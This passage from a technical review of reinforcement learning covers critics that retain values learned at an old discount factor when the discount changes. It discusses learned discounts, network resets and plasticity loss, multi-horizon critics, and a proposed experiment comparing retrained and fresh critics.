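We would expect this result if old-horizon values persist. If the critic had corrected its values as fast as γ moved, the input should have made little difference. But Xu and colleagues compared scores, not value errors, so the evidence is indirect. The actor also received the input, so it may have been the policy that couldn't keep up. And each agent learned its own discounts, so the one without the input may have learned worse ones.

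The discount also moved slowly, which makes a large lag less likely. Xu and colleagues' agent adjusts a number x and calculates γ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) from it, so its effective horizon is 1 + e^x. The optimizer, Adam, usually changes x by at most about 0.001 per update, so the horizon changes by at most about 0.1% and takes at least roughly 700 updates to double.

For the constant-reward agent at a horizon of 100, the correct value would then rise by up to 0.1 per update. With exact one-step backups, the critic would stay about 10 below the correct value. With exact 20-step backups, the length used in these experiments, the gap would be less than 0.5. If the critic moved only a tenth of the way to each 20-step target, the gap would be about 5, or 5% of the correct value. That gap seems too small to explain a loss of 85 points. Either the real networks learned much more slowly than this, or part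 of the loss has another cause.

One could separate these explanations by recording how γ changed in one run and replaying that sequence in agents with and without the input. Comparing each critic's value estimates with observed returns discounted at the current γ would show how far it lagged.

Even a critic that takes γ as an input may predict values badly after a sudden change in γ. Suppose it has learned that the constant-reward value is 100 at γ = 0.99, and how fast that value changes with γ nearby. If it extrapolates linearly, it predicts 110 at γ = 0.991, where the correct value is 111. At γ = 0.9 it predicts −800, where the correct value is 10. A real network wouldn't follow a straight line exactly, but it still has to extrapolate to discounts it hasn't trained on. The Atari result is therefore better evidence about gradual changes than about a single drop from 0.99 to 0.9.

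### A second test with a smaller effect

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, repeated part of this experiment with new code. Their agent's median score was 240% when it learned γ alone without the input and 243% with a fixed discount, so the harm from a moving discount had almost disappeared.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 183% came from human starts, while Zahavy and colleagues compare their baseline with Xu and colleagues' result of 257.1% from no-op starts. Zahavy and colleagues' tuning rule also penalizes changes in γ that would change the policy, which may have made those changes less disruptive. When they added the input and let the agent learn λ as well, the agent scored 280.6%, though λ could account for some of that gain.

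Their best agent, STACX, scored 364% without discount inputs and about 307% with them. It has three actor-critic pairs that share features, and it learns a separate discount and several other settings for each pair. Only the main pair chooses actions, and the other two are there to improve the shared features.

A likely reason is that the main critic's discount changed little. It started at 0.99 and converged to the reference value of 0.995, so the effective horizon only doubled, from 100 steps to 200. The discounts of the other two pairs often changed during training and ended up lower. Those pairs never choose an action, so old-horizon values in their critics could affect the agent's behaviour only through the shared features.

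These experiments suggest that discount conditioning can help some agents a lot but isn't always necessary. They don't show that a critic without conditioning keeps accurate values, since Zahavy and colleagues also compared scores rather than value accuracy.

### Which way learned discounts move

Hand-set schedules almost always raise γ, but learned discounts can also fall. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent on the 57 Atari games and had it learn γ with an undiscounted reference (γ′ = 1). The effective horizon rose to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but shrank during training in Surround and Double Dunk.

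The agent did slightly better than one with a hand-tuned discount, and much better than one that used undiscounted returns in its ordinary updates. So its critic worked well enough even though the discount fell in some games and rose in others. This is some of the only evidence from deep networks about a falling discount, but it is weak because Hessel and colleagues did not compare value errors between the two groups of games.

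Their agent also used PopArt, a method that helps with changes in the size of the values. The network predicts a normalized value n(s), and the agent converts this to an ordinary value:

V(s) = μ + σn(s)

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the learning targets. If every step gives a reward of 1, the correct value rises from 100 to 1,000 as γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999. PopArt adjusts σ so that the larger targets don't cause excessively large updates. Whenever μ or σ changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer to keep every value estimate exactly the same. It therefore leaves old-horizon values in place at first and makes it easier for later updates to correct them.

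A learned discount can fall even when the agent's goal is long-term. In one test, Hessel and colleagues started a tabular agent in the middle of a row of nine states. Each step left gave a reward of −1, each step right gave a reward that grew along the row, and the right end gave a bonus of 9. The agent learned best with fixed discounts between 0.5 and 0.9. When it started at 0.95 and learned γ, it lowered the discount and performed about as well as with the best fixed discount, even though the reference return was undiscounted.

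Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in a chain that alternated between steps with a reward of 0.1 and steps with a random reward that averaged zero. Their method learned a separate discount for each state. It set the discount high where the reward was reliable and low where it was random, because this made the agent's predictions more accurate. A learned γ therefore reflects what helps the agent learn and doesn't directly measure how far ahead the task requires it to look.

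### When short-horizon values keep the horizon short

A critic can also affect which discount the agent learns. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) point out in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* that standard methods judge updates at γ′ but use a critic trained at the current γ, which is usually lower. The critic therefore gives too little weight to distant rewards.

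Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 after 20 steps. With γ′ = 1, waiting is better. But if the agent's γ is 0.95 and it judges the choice with a one-step return, the critic discounts the delayed reward for the remaining 19 steps, so waiting appears to be worth only 1.5 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.57. Updates that make the agent more short-sighted look like improvements, so the meta-gradient lowers γ, and the critic then learns more short-sighted values.

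Bonnet and colleagues showed this failure in Discounting Chain, a simple task in which the agent's first action has consequences much later. They started γ at 0.95 and set the reference discount γ′ to 1. Over ten random seeds, agents using two versions of the standard method failed to raise γ and settled on the short-sighted policy. When the agents instead evaluated their updates with values at γ′, γ rose and they found the best policy.

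Bonnet and colleagues gave the agents the exact values for their current discount, so a slow critic did not cause this failure. An agent can still use an up-to-date critic for a purpose that requires a different discount. Rescaling the advantages to average zero didn't help either, because the meta-gradient still pointed the wrong way.

When an agent has to learn its values, the remedy is to give the critic network a second output trained at γ′. Bonnet and colleagues stopped this output from changing the features it shares with the first, so the ordinary critic learned as before. They tested this on Snake, a game where the agent has to plan ahead to avoid running into its own body. γ started at 0.8 and rose faster with the second output, which improved returns during training. Agents with and without the second output eventually reached the maximum return, so here the bias slowed learning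 but didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that the Snake agents evaluated updates using up to five observed rewards before relying on the critic, compared with one in Discounting Chain.

The same bias could have affected the Atari agents, because at γ′ = 0.995 a 20-step return still gives the critic's estimate a weight of 0.90. This suggests another possible explanation for Xu and colleagues' result. A critic that receives γ as an input can also estimate values at γ′. If their agent used it that way, the input would have made its evaluation of γ more accurate as well as helping the critic keep up with changes in γ.

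Even with the right critic, the meta-gradient wouldn't be exact. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that noise in the agent's own updates also biases the meta-gradient.

### A separate discount for every state

The separate discounts that *AdaGamma* learns make the problem harder. A small network chooses the discount γ(s) for each state s, between 0.9 and 0.999. The obvious way to train it is to minimize the squared TD error,

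[r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s)]²

This fails because γ(s) also sets the critic's target. The critic adjusts V(s) to whatever discount it gets, so the average error provides little signal for choosing a discount. But a lower discount reduces the noise that V(s′) adds to the target. The variance of that noise is proportional to γ², so it is 17% lower at 0.9 than at 0.99. The discount network can therefore reduce its loss by lowering the discount everywhere, without learning anything about individual states.

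In a simulated robot navigation task, the discounts collapsed under the squared TD error. They averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 across 2,048 test states, despite extra penalties meant to keep them reasonable. Without those penalties, every discount fell to the minimum of 0.9. Even when the discounts were scored on data that the critic hadn't just trained on, their average fell to 0.9 in all three tasks.

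The method avoids this with a return-consistency objective,

[r + γ(s)V(s′) − G]²

where G is a five-step return that uses a separate reference discount. The network can't change G by changing γ(s), so lowering the discount no longer reduces the loss automatically. With this objective, the discounts averaged 0.971 and had a standard deviation of 0.022, about 15 times as large as before. The spread stayed about the same without the extra penalties, so the new objective was what prevented the collapse. The agent's average return was only slightly higher, at 27.2 compared with 26.4.

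The objective may also help the critic discard old-horizon values. Ignoring the penalties, the loss is zero when γ(s) = (G − r)/V(s′). Suppose the reference discount is 0.98 and every step gives a reward of 1, so the correct value is 50:

| Value the critic holds | Five-step return G | Discount that fits | Discount within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, correct at 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100, learned at 0.99 | 95.2 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
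| 10, learned at 0.9 | 13.8 | 1.28 | 0.999 |

The learned discount drops below the reference when the old value is too high and rises above it when the old value is too low, which corrects the value faster in both cases. Because the discount partly reflects the critic's errors, we can't treat it as the right horizon for that state until the critic has caught up.

The full method also moves the reference discount. In the version built on soft actor-critic (SAC), after an initial period, the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the average learned discount every five episodes. As with a single moving discount, exact backups can follow these discounts if they change slowly enough, but the guarantee that *AdaGamma* proves is very demanding at long horizons. With rewards of at most 1 and without SAC's bonus for random actions, one-step backups are guaranteed a final error below 1 only if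 discounts capped at 0.9 change by no more than 0.001 per backup. If the cap is 0.999, the limit is one billionth. The proof covers tables and discounts that change independently of the critic, so it doesn't guarantee that the neural-network version keeps up.

In practice the method scored well. These are its average rewards with SAC over five seeds, alongside those of agents with fixed discounts:

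| Task | Fixed at 0.99 | Best fixed discount tried | Learned for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (walking) | 5,371 | 6,346 | 6,908 |
| Ant (walking) | 3,101 | 3,779 | 4,130 |
| Robot navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 | 28.3 |

In the two walking tasks, a better fixed discount would have provided about two-thirds of the improvement over 0.99. The result for Ant is also uncertain, because the method's standard deviation there was 1,155. In the navigation task, the average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4, though costs varied widely too. With PPO, the method also beat a fixed discount of 0.99 on all three tasks.

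The logistics company JD tested the SAC version for four weeks in a system that chooses which coupons to offer customers. About a million users took part, and ordinary SAC chose the coupons for half of them. The learned discount factors consistently produced more orders per user, while both groups received almost the same overall level of coupon subsidy.

These critics clearly learned useful values while their discounts were changing. But the comparisons don't show whether the changes hurt performance, because the agents with fixed discounts also lacked separate discounts for different states. One could test this by training a new agent from the start with the discounts that a trained agent ended up with. If the new agent did better, values learned at the old horizon would be one possible reason.

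## Does the network have to be reset? Critics retrained at a lower discount

No published experiment appears to have lowered γ partway through training and then compared a critic that kept its weights with one that started afresh. The closest experiment is in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which resumed training a skilled agent but reported results only for longer horizons. Some of Hessel and colleagues' Atari agents lowered their own discounts, but nobody checked how accurate the agents' value estimates were afterwards. We therefore have to infer from studies of other changes whether continued training at γ_new is enough, or whether some or all of the network's weights must be reset to random values.

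### What a reset removes

If a table stores the values and the new data covers every state, the critic reaches the right values with or without a reset, so the only possible benefit of a reset is faster learning. Resetting the values to zero speeds up learning when zero is closer to the correct value than the old estimate is. For example, if a single reward of 1 is d steps away and γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the old value is too high by 0.99^d − 0.9^d, and zero is too low by 0.9^d. Zero is therefore closer if the reward is eight or more steps away. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the old value is always closer than zero, so a reset makes more sense before lowering the discount factor than before raising it.

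Resetting can help much more where data is missing. The linear critic described earlier, which trained only on state A after the drop to γ = 0.9, valued state B at 55 instead of 10. If the designer first sets both weights to zero, training on A brings them to (10, 0), which values B at 5. In the version where A sometimes leads to B, A and B settle at 6.9 and 3.4 after a reset, compared with 37.9 and 69 without one. The values after a reset are too low, but the errors are far smaller.

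The reset has to include the target network. Otherwise the new critic learns old-horizon values from the old copy.

Designers can also reset only the output layer. This discards the old value estimates but keeps the features learned at γ_old. Experiments are needed to tell whether those features are worth keeping.

### Early experience that later training doesn't undo

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that a deep network may need a reset. "Primacy bias" is their term for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning.

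In one experiment, researchers used the actor-critic algorithm SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. After collecting only 100 transitions, they updated the agent 100,000 times on them and then went back to ordinary training. The agent still hadn't recovered after nearly a million new transitions. Penalizing large weights didn't help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized agent, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. So the buffer contained the data needed to learn the task, but the first agent's networks could no longer make good use of it.

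Their remedy is to reset part or all of the agent's networks periodically and keep the buffer. This table gives SAC's scores on ten simulated control tasks, averaged over the middle half of the runs:

| Updates per environment step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

The more an agent trains on the same data, the more a reset helps. At one update per step, resets lowered the average, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Retraining a critic at a lower discount on a fixed set of stored transitions may involve many updates per transition, the situation where an old network did worst.

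They also observed that a deep critic can keep greatly inflated values through a long period of ordinary training. In some runs the critic's estimates diverged and were still abnormally large after hundreds of thousands of further steps. Resets solved this. But divergence is an extreme case of old values being too high, because bootstrapping itself drove the values up. A critic that has learned sensible values at γ = 0.99 starts with much smaller errors, and lowering γ weakens the feedback that causes divergence.

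The best number of layers to reset depended on the task. For SPR, an Atari agent that learns from few frames, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 is human performance. Resetting all five layers noticeably hurt performance. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, resetting the last three of seven layers was slightly better than resetting only the last. When DrQ's networks were reset one at a time, resetting the critic mattered most, but resetting the actor, critic and target network together was the most reliable.

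Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful. Changing the discount doesn't require emptying it, because stored transitions remain usable at any γ. In tasks where the original agent already did well, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

None of these experiments changed the discount. They show that training on new data doesn't always repair a network, but the damage came from overfitting a small or early dataset. A critic that has trained at γ_old on millions of varied transitions may not have this problem.

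### Large old targets and leftover features

A network has lost plasticity if it can no longer learn a new target as well as a freshly initialized network could. Rawat lists several causes, including units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and features that become too similar. Making the network bigger reduces the problem, but *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that even the largest network that fit on one GPU still lost plasticity on simple classification tasks.

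One cause of plasticity loss, training on targets with a large average, bears directly on lowering a discount. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict random numbers from images of handwritten digits, with a constant added to every number. They then gave the networks new random targets. Networks first trained with a larger constant learned the new targets less well, even when those targets averaged zero.

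Something similar happens to the constant-reward agent when its correct value falls from 100 to 10. Lyle and colleagues' analysis suggests that a network represents a large constant along a single direction in its features, which outweighs the differences between inputs. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it, particularly when the new targets averaged zero. After a drop in discount, a critic may therefore be slow to learn the differences between states that determine which action is best.

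They also found that sudden changes do more harm than gradual ones. When they repeatedly replaced 1% of the labels in an image dataset with new random ones, the network kept learning almost normally. Replacing 10% at a time made performance decline much faster. This is a reason to lower γ in small steps.

Bootstrapping already softens the change somewhat. With one-step targets, the constant-reward critic's first target after the drop is only 9 below its current estimate, whereas with full observed returns it is 90 below. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a squared-error loss turns large errors into large gradients, which can make the weights grow rapidly. Long returns remove old values in fewer updates, but their larger errors may cause this kind of weight growth.

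Replacing squared error with a classification loss might help. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), networks trained with squared error fit their targets more slowly as a constant added to the targets grew. Networks that classified the targets into 101 bins reached about the same error whatever the constant was. The experiment raised the targets, as increasing γ does, so we can only infer that classification would also help when γ decreases.

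Earlier training can also make a network less accurate on new data, even when the network fits its new targets well. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes they altered the training data, for example by giving some images wrong labels and gradually correcting them. The final accuracy on the training images was almost the same as without the alterations, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower and did not recover.

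They then varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Nearly useless features did little lasting harm, but features that were fairly useful and not ideal markedly reduced accuracy on new images, apparently because the network reused them instead of learning better ones. Features learned at γ = 0.99 are probably also useful but not ideal when γ falls to 0.9, since values at both discounts depend on the same rewards and transitions. If so, a critic could match the returns in its training data and still be wrong on other states.

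Igl and colleagues' remedy, ITER, periodically trains a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs and then discards the old one. It improved performance on several games with randomly generated levels. After a change of discount, however, copying the outputs would give the new network new features but the old-horizon values. ITER also trains the new network on ordinary reinforcement-learning losses and gradually reduces the weight on copying. With γ_new in those losses, the new critic could eventually move away from the old values, but a designer who wants to remove them would do better not to copy the critic at all.

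Early in the development of OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent, the team added an extra input for an experiment they soon abandoned. Their tools couldn't easily remove it, so its 128 learned weights stayed in the network. Much later, a team member found that setting these weights to zero gave a version that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified agent. Months of further training hadn't produced this improvement. The team suspected that the change barely affected the shaped reward used in training, so training did little to push the weights toward zero. Values learned at the old horizon could persist in a critic for the same reason if they hardly affect its training loss.

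### Recent alternatives to a full reset

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that agents lose plasticity mostly early in training, and lose more when their observations are noisy. With periodic resets, agents lost less plasticity after each successive reset, and eventually almost none. When layer normalization was added to the resets, agents kept losing plasticity after each one, so the benefits of the two remedies don't simply add. The paper also distinguishes plasticity loss, which tends to reduce performance gradually, from unstable TD learning, which is catastrophic. If the main danger is early in training, lowering the discount late in a run may do less damage than the label experiments suggest.

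Other recent methods keep the old critic and add to it. *GB-DQN* (2025), designed for changing environments, trains additional networks to correct the old value network's remaining error. If the discount dropped from 0.99 to 0.9, an added network would have to learn a correction of −90 for the constant-reward agent. It could do so where it has data, but elsewhere the correction might stay near zero and leave the old value in place.

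*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. It adds a second, randomly initialized critic for the later stage. This critic should adapt well to new data, but its poor early estimates can do harm, so the method trains it on old and new data before fine-tuning begins. The same precaution would suit a fresh critic at γ_new, which could first learn from the replay buffer while the actor stays fixed.

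Some evidence suggests that discarding a pretrained critic does little harm. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports that pretraining the critic gave no advantage in fine-tuning. It attributes this to the pretrained critic estimating the values of the original policy, when fine-tuning needs the values of a better one, although many of the original policy's actions remain the best ones. Values learned at the old horizon have a similar mismatch, but in the discount rather than the policy.

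*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) works on the states and actions that no longer receive updates. It moves their values a small fraction η of the way towards a baseline b at each step, so after τ steps without an update

Q − b = (1 − η)^τ (Q_old − b)

where Q_old is the value at the last update. The method is meant for environments that change, but it would also help with the agent that avoids a path it values at −163.6 long after the correct value has become −2.4. With η = 0.001 and a baseline of 0, the estimate would rise above −10, the value of the path the agent now takes, after about 2,800 steps. The agent would then try the other path and learn its real value. The drawback is that the method also erodes correct values if the agent doesn't revisit them.

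### BBF lowers the discount at every reset

The Atari agent BBF comes closest to combining a lower discount with a reset. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023) built it to learn from only 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours. Every 40,000 gradient updates, they reinitialize its final layers and move its convolutional layers, which process the image, halfway towards random values. At the same time, they lower γ from 0.997 to 0.97. It rises back to 0.997 over the next 10,000 updates and stays there until the next reset.

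Each reset therefore shortens the effective horizon from about 333 steps to 33. At eight updates per step of play, BBF goes through roughly 20 such cycles. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, it scored 1.045 on a scale where 1 is human performance. SR-SPR, the agent it builds on, scored 0.631.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed BBF's components one at a time. Performance fell when they left out the resets, when they moved the convolutional layers only 20% of the way towards random values, and when they kept γ constant. On 29 games they hadn't used to design the agent, each component again made a large difference.

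These results show that an agent can do very well with a repeatedly falling discount if it is also reset, but not that the falling discount makes the reset necessary. The agent with a constant γ had resets but no drop in discount. In the agent without resets, γ presumably climbed only once, because each climb starts with a reset. The missing comparison is an agent that keeps its weights while its discount falls and rises on the same schedule.

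Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. BBF's main version makes eight updates per step, and Nikishin and colleagues found that resets help a lot at high update rates even with a constant discount. After each reset, BBF also shortens its returns from ten steps to three on the same schedule as it raises γ. The bootstrapped value therefore has a weight of 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, in the target at the start of a cycle and 0.997³, or 0.99, at the end. The longer returns would help remove old values even without a reset.

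Another problem is that BBF's schedule always returns to 0.997, so values learned at that discount in one cycle are nearly right for the end of the next. An agent that failed to discard them might even benefit. Someone who lowers γ permanently needs the agent to discard the old values, and BBF's scores don't measure how long that would take.

### What a critic trained at a low discount looks like

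The natural way to judge whether a retrained critic has lost its old values is to compare it with a critic trained at γ_new from the start. The critic trained from the start will have errors, and they follow a pattern of their own.

A low discount factor can improve value estimates. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer showed in 2008 that an agent that can only approximate values can find a better policy for the original long-horizon task by planning with an artificially low discount factor. Their main example was the game Tetris, where rewards are rare. Amit and colleagues later showed that a lower discount factor acts like a penalty on large values, which helps to explain the improvement.

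With a tabular critic, that penalty doesn't change the values of states outside the data. A critic trained at γ = 0.99 may still have large values for those states, while a new one that starts at zero has small values there.

Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify a related benefit of a low discount for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It makes them more pessimistic, as well as reducing the amount of data they need. Planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 is the same as planning at 0.99 with an added 9% chance at each step that the episode ends with no further reward. With positive rewards, this discourages the agent from relying on distant outcomes for which it has little data. A critic that has kept high values for actions missing from the dataset can have the opposite effect.

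A lower discount factor isn't always better. On a set of maze tasks with rare rewards, *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital for good performance. In tasks like these, a fresh critic trained at a low discount factor may have almost nothing to learn from.

Low-discount critics seem to be more accurate on data they haven't trained on. Zhang and colleagues found signs in four of six robot tasks that a critic with γ = 1 made worse predictions for new states than one with a lower discount. *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (2023) trained critics to evaluate several older policies using data mostly from a new one. At the full horizon, the estimates were unstable and lower than the observed returns, but a shorter horizon avoided the problem.

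A low discount can also make it hard to choose actions. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen and colleagues (2019) argue that this is because the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, varies so much across states. A network has to be accurate enough for the smallest gaps while also fitting the largest.

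Suppose an agent in a long corridor can step towards a reward of 1 or away from it, and a step away costs two steps in total. If the reward is d steps away after a correct move, the gap is γ^d − γ^(d+2):

| Distance to the reward | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Gap at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.019 | 0.11 |
| 60 steps | 0.011 | 0.00034 |
| 100 steps | 0.0073 | 0.000005 |

When the reward is 100 steps away instead of 5, the gap between the values of the right and wrong directions is smaller by a factor of 2.6 at γ = 0.99 and by a factor of about 22,000 at γ = 0.9. A network whose estimates are off by 0.01 could easily choose the wrong direction at γ = 0.9 when the reward is far away. To address this, Van Seijen and colleagues learn the values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the gaps more similar in size.

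The gaps are also small enough for a slight remnant of the old values to determine the agent's behaviour. At 60 steps, 10% of the old gap is 0.0011, three times the correct gap at γ = 0.9. Here both discounts favour the same direction, so the remnant would make the agent look more competent. Where they favour different directions, it could make the agent pursue a distant reward that it should now ignore. So if a retrained critic scores higher than a fresh one, it may be because it has kept some of its long horizon.

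### A test with three critics

A test would start with one agent trained at γ_old = 0.99 until it stops improving. The experimenter would save its policy, critic and replay buffer, then train three critics at γ_new = 0.9. The first would keep all the saved critic's weights, the second would reinitialize only the output layer, and the third would start from random weights. Each critic's target network would start as a copy of that critic.

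All three critics should receive the same transitions in the same order and the same number of updates. The policy should stay fixed at first, since otherwise each critic would soon be estimating the values of a different policy. The experimenter should also clear the optimizer's running averages in all three cases to remove a possible confound. Nikishin and colleagues found that clearing them made almost no difference to learning.

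The basic measurement is the error against observed returns at both discounts. The experimenter runs the fixed policy from a set of test states and discounts the same rewards once at 0.9 and once at 0.99. About 44 steps cover 99% of the total weight at 0.9, and about 460 steps are needed at 0.99. With enough runs per state to average out the noise, one can calculate how much of the old horizon is left:

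remaining share = (V − G_new) / (G_old − G_new)

where V is the critic's estimate and G_new and G_old are the average returns at the two discounts. If every step gives a reward of 1, an estimate of 55 means that half of the original residual remains. In practice one would fit this share across many states, because it becomes unreliable where the two returns are nearly equal. The fresh critic shows how large a share can appear through ordinary error alone.

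An average error can hide errors that change the agent's choices, so the test should also include choices where the better option depends on the discount. For example, the agent could take a reward of 1 now or 3 after 20 steps. The delayed reward is worth 2.45 at γ = 0.99 and 0.36 at γ = 0.9, so waiting is correct only at the higher discount. After the switch to 0.9, a critic that valued the immediate reward correctly would still prefer to wait if its estimate for the delayed reward kept more than 30% of the gap between the old and new values. Varying the delays and rewards would show how small a remaining error can still change a choice. The training data must include both options, because otherwise missing data could cause the wrong choice.

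To measure errors outside the data, the experimenter would remove all transitions from one region of the environment before retraining, then start test runs there. The two critics with old weights were trained on that region at γ_old, while the fresh critic was never trained on it. A low error in the critics with old weights could therefore mean that the old features are useful, and a high error could mean that old values remain. The sign of the error and the remaining share help distinguish these effects. With positive rewards, old values make the estimates too high, whereas a fresh critic that generalizes weakly will probably make them too low.

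The most useful result would be a curve for each critic, from perhaps a thousand updates to several million. If the critic with all its old weights catches up with the fresh one on all three measures, continued training is enough, and the curve shows how many updates it takes. If only the critic with a new output layer catches up, the old values were mostly in that layer, and a full reset would discard useful features. If both stay wrong outside the data while the fresh critic does better, the old features are part of the problem.

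A retrained critic might learn slowly because it has already been trained for a long time. To check this, the experimenter could train another critic at 0.9 throughout, using the same data and as many updates as the original received at 0.99, and then give it the same retraining. If it also learned more slowly than a fresh critic, long prior training would explain at least part of the delay.

Finally, the experimenter would give each critic an identical copy of the old actor and continue training. This would show whether differences between the critics lead to different behaviour, and for how long. Repeating the test with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 would show whether resets matter more when the horizon gets shorter, as the calculations with tables and linear critics suggest.

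## Must new values replace old ones? Several horizons at once, and old values placed in the reward

Every critic discussed so far holds one set of values, so learning the values for γ_new overwrites those for γ_old. An agent can instead keep values for several discounts and choose which ones to act on. A change of discount then takes effect immediately, but the old-horizon values remain in the agent. They can also remain in its reward, and training at γ_new does not remove them from there, however long it continues.

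### A separate output for each discount

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) gave a Q-learning agent several output layers, or heads, on top of one set of shared features. Each head i has its own discount γᵢ and, in the simplest form, its own learning target:

r + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

If every step gives a reward of 1, the heads for discount factors 0.9 and 0.99 hold values of 10 and 100. To lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, a designer only has to make the agent act on the 0.9 head.

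Fedus and colleagues wanted an agent that discounts hyperbolically, as people and animals seem to, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t steps. No single γ produces these weights, but a mixture of discounts does, because

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, for example, averaging γ² over all discounts from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, the hyperbolic weight for a delay of two steps. The agent approximates the integral with a weighted sum of its heads' outputs.

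They built this on Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and ran it on 19 Atari games with three seeds each. It beat Rainbow on 14 of the games. A second version learned with the same heads but chose actions using a single fixed discount, and it did nearly as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning several horizons at once, probably because this gave the network better features.

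The heads still affect one another. Rainbow replays transitions with large TD errors more often, and Fedus and colleagues averaged these errors over all the heads. This way of choosing transitions made a multi-head agent worse in four of ten games. Early tests suggested that using only the longest-horizon head's error worked better. The heads also share features, and Che and colleagues calculated that the longest-horizon head can dominate the changes to them.

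The head that the agent uses to choose actions also determines what data it collects. If the agent has acted with the 0.9 head for a long time, the 0.99 head has recently been trained only on states that the short-horizon policy visits. Its values for other states may be out of date if the environment has changed.

### Long-horizon values built from short-horizon ones

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, store differences between values instead of the values themselves. Their method, TD(Δ), uses a series of rising discounts. The first component is the ordinary value function for the lowest discount, and each later component is the amount that the next discount adds:

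W_z = V_{γ_z} − V_{γ_{z−1}}

Subtracting the Bellman equations for the two discounts gives each component an equation of its own:

W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{γ_{z−1}}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

This is a Bellman equation in which the shorter-horizon value of the next state replaces the reward. With a reward of 1 per step and discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, the first component is 10 and the second is 90, since 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90. The agent adds the two components to get the value at 0.99 and uses the first alone as the value at 0.9.

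To raise the discount factor, a designer can add another component, starting at zero, to the value estimate. Romoff and colleagues note that this leaves the current estimate unchanged, and they suggest it for agents whose discount factor rises during training, though they did not test it. The value at 0.9 stays available and correct while the agent learns the new component. With exact backups, adding the component saves no time, because the total approaches the correct value exactly as fast as if the agent had kept its old values and trained at 0.99.

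In TD(Δ), the targets for longer-horizon estimates use shorter-horizon estimates, but never the reverse. So if a table stores the components, long-horizon values can't affect the estimate for a discount factor of 0.9. However, an error in a short-horizon component affects the estimates for every longer horizon.

Splitting the values doesn't by itself speed up learning. Romoff and colleagues proved that with a linear critic, equal learning rates and matching returns, the components add up to what an ordinary critic would have learned. Any gain must come from treating the components differently, for example by using shorter returns for shorter horizons, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

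They tested the method with PPO on nine Atari games, with ten seeds each. These are some of the average scores at the end of training:

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO with TD(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 29,074 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,273 |
| Q-bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,428 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 396 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,118 |

TD(Δ) helped when rewards were frequent but did badly in the two games where rewards were rarest. Romoff and colleagues attribute the failures to bias from the short-horizon components. When they tuned the discounts and used only two components, performance in both games rose to about PPO's level. These results are a reason for caution about the head-start view, because short-horizon values sometimes did a lot of harm when they fed into long-horizon ones.

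An agent can also estimate long-horizon values without storing any. Tang and colleagues show how to build them from values at a lower discount. If γ is the lower discount and γ′ the higher one,

V_γ′ = Σ_{k=0}^∞ [(γ′ − γ)(I − γP)^(−1) P]^k V_γ

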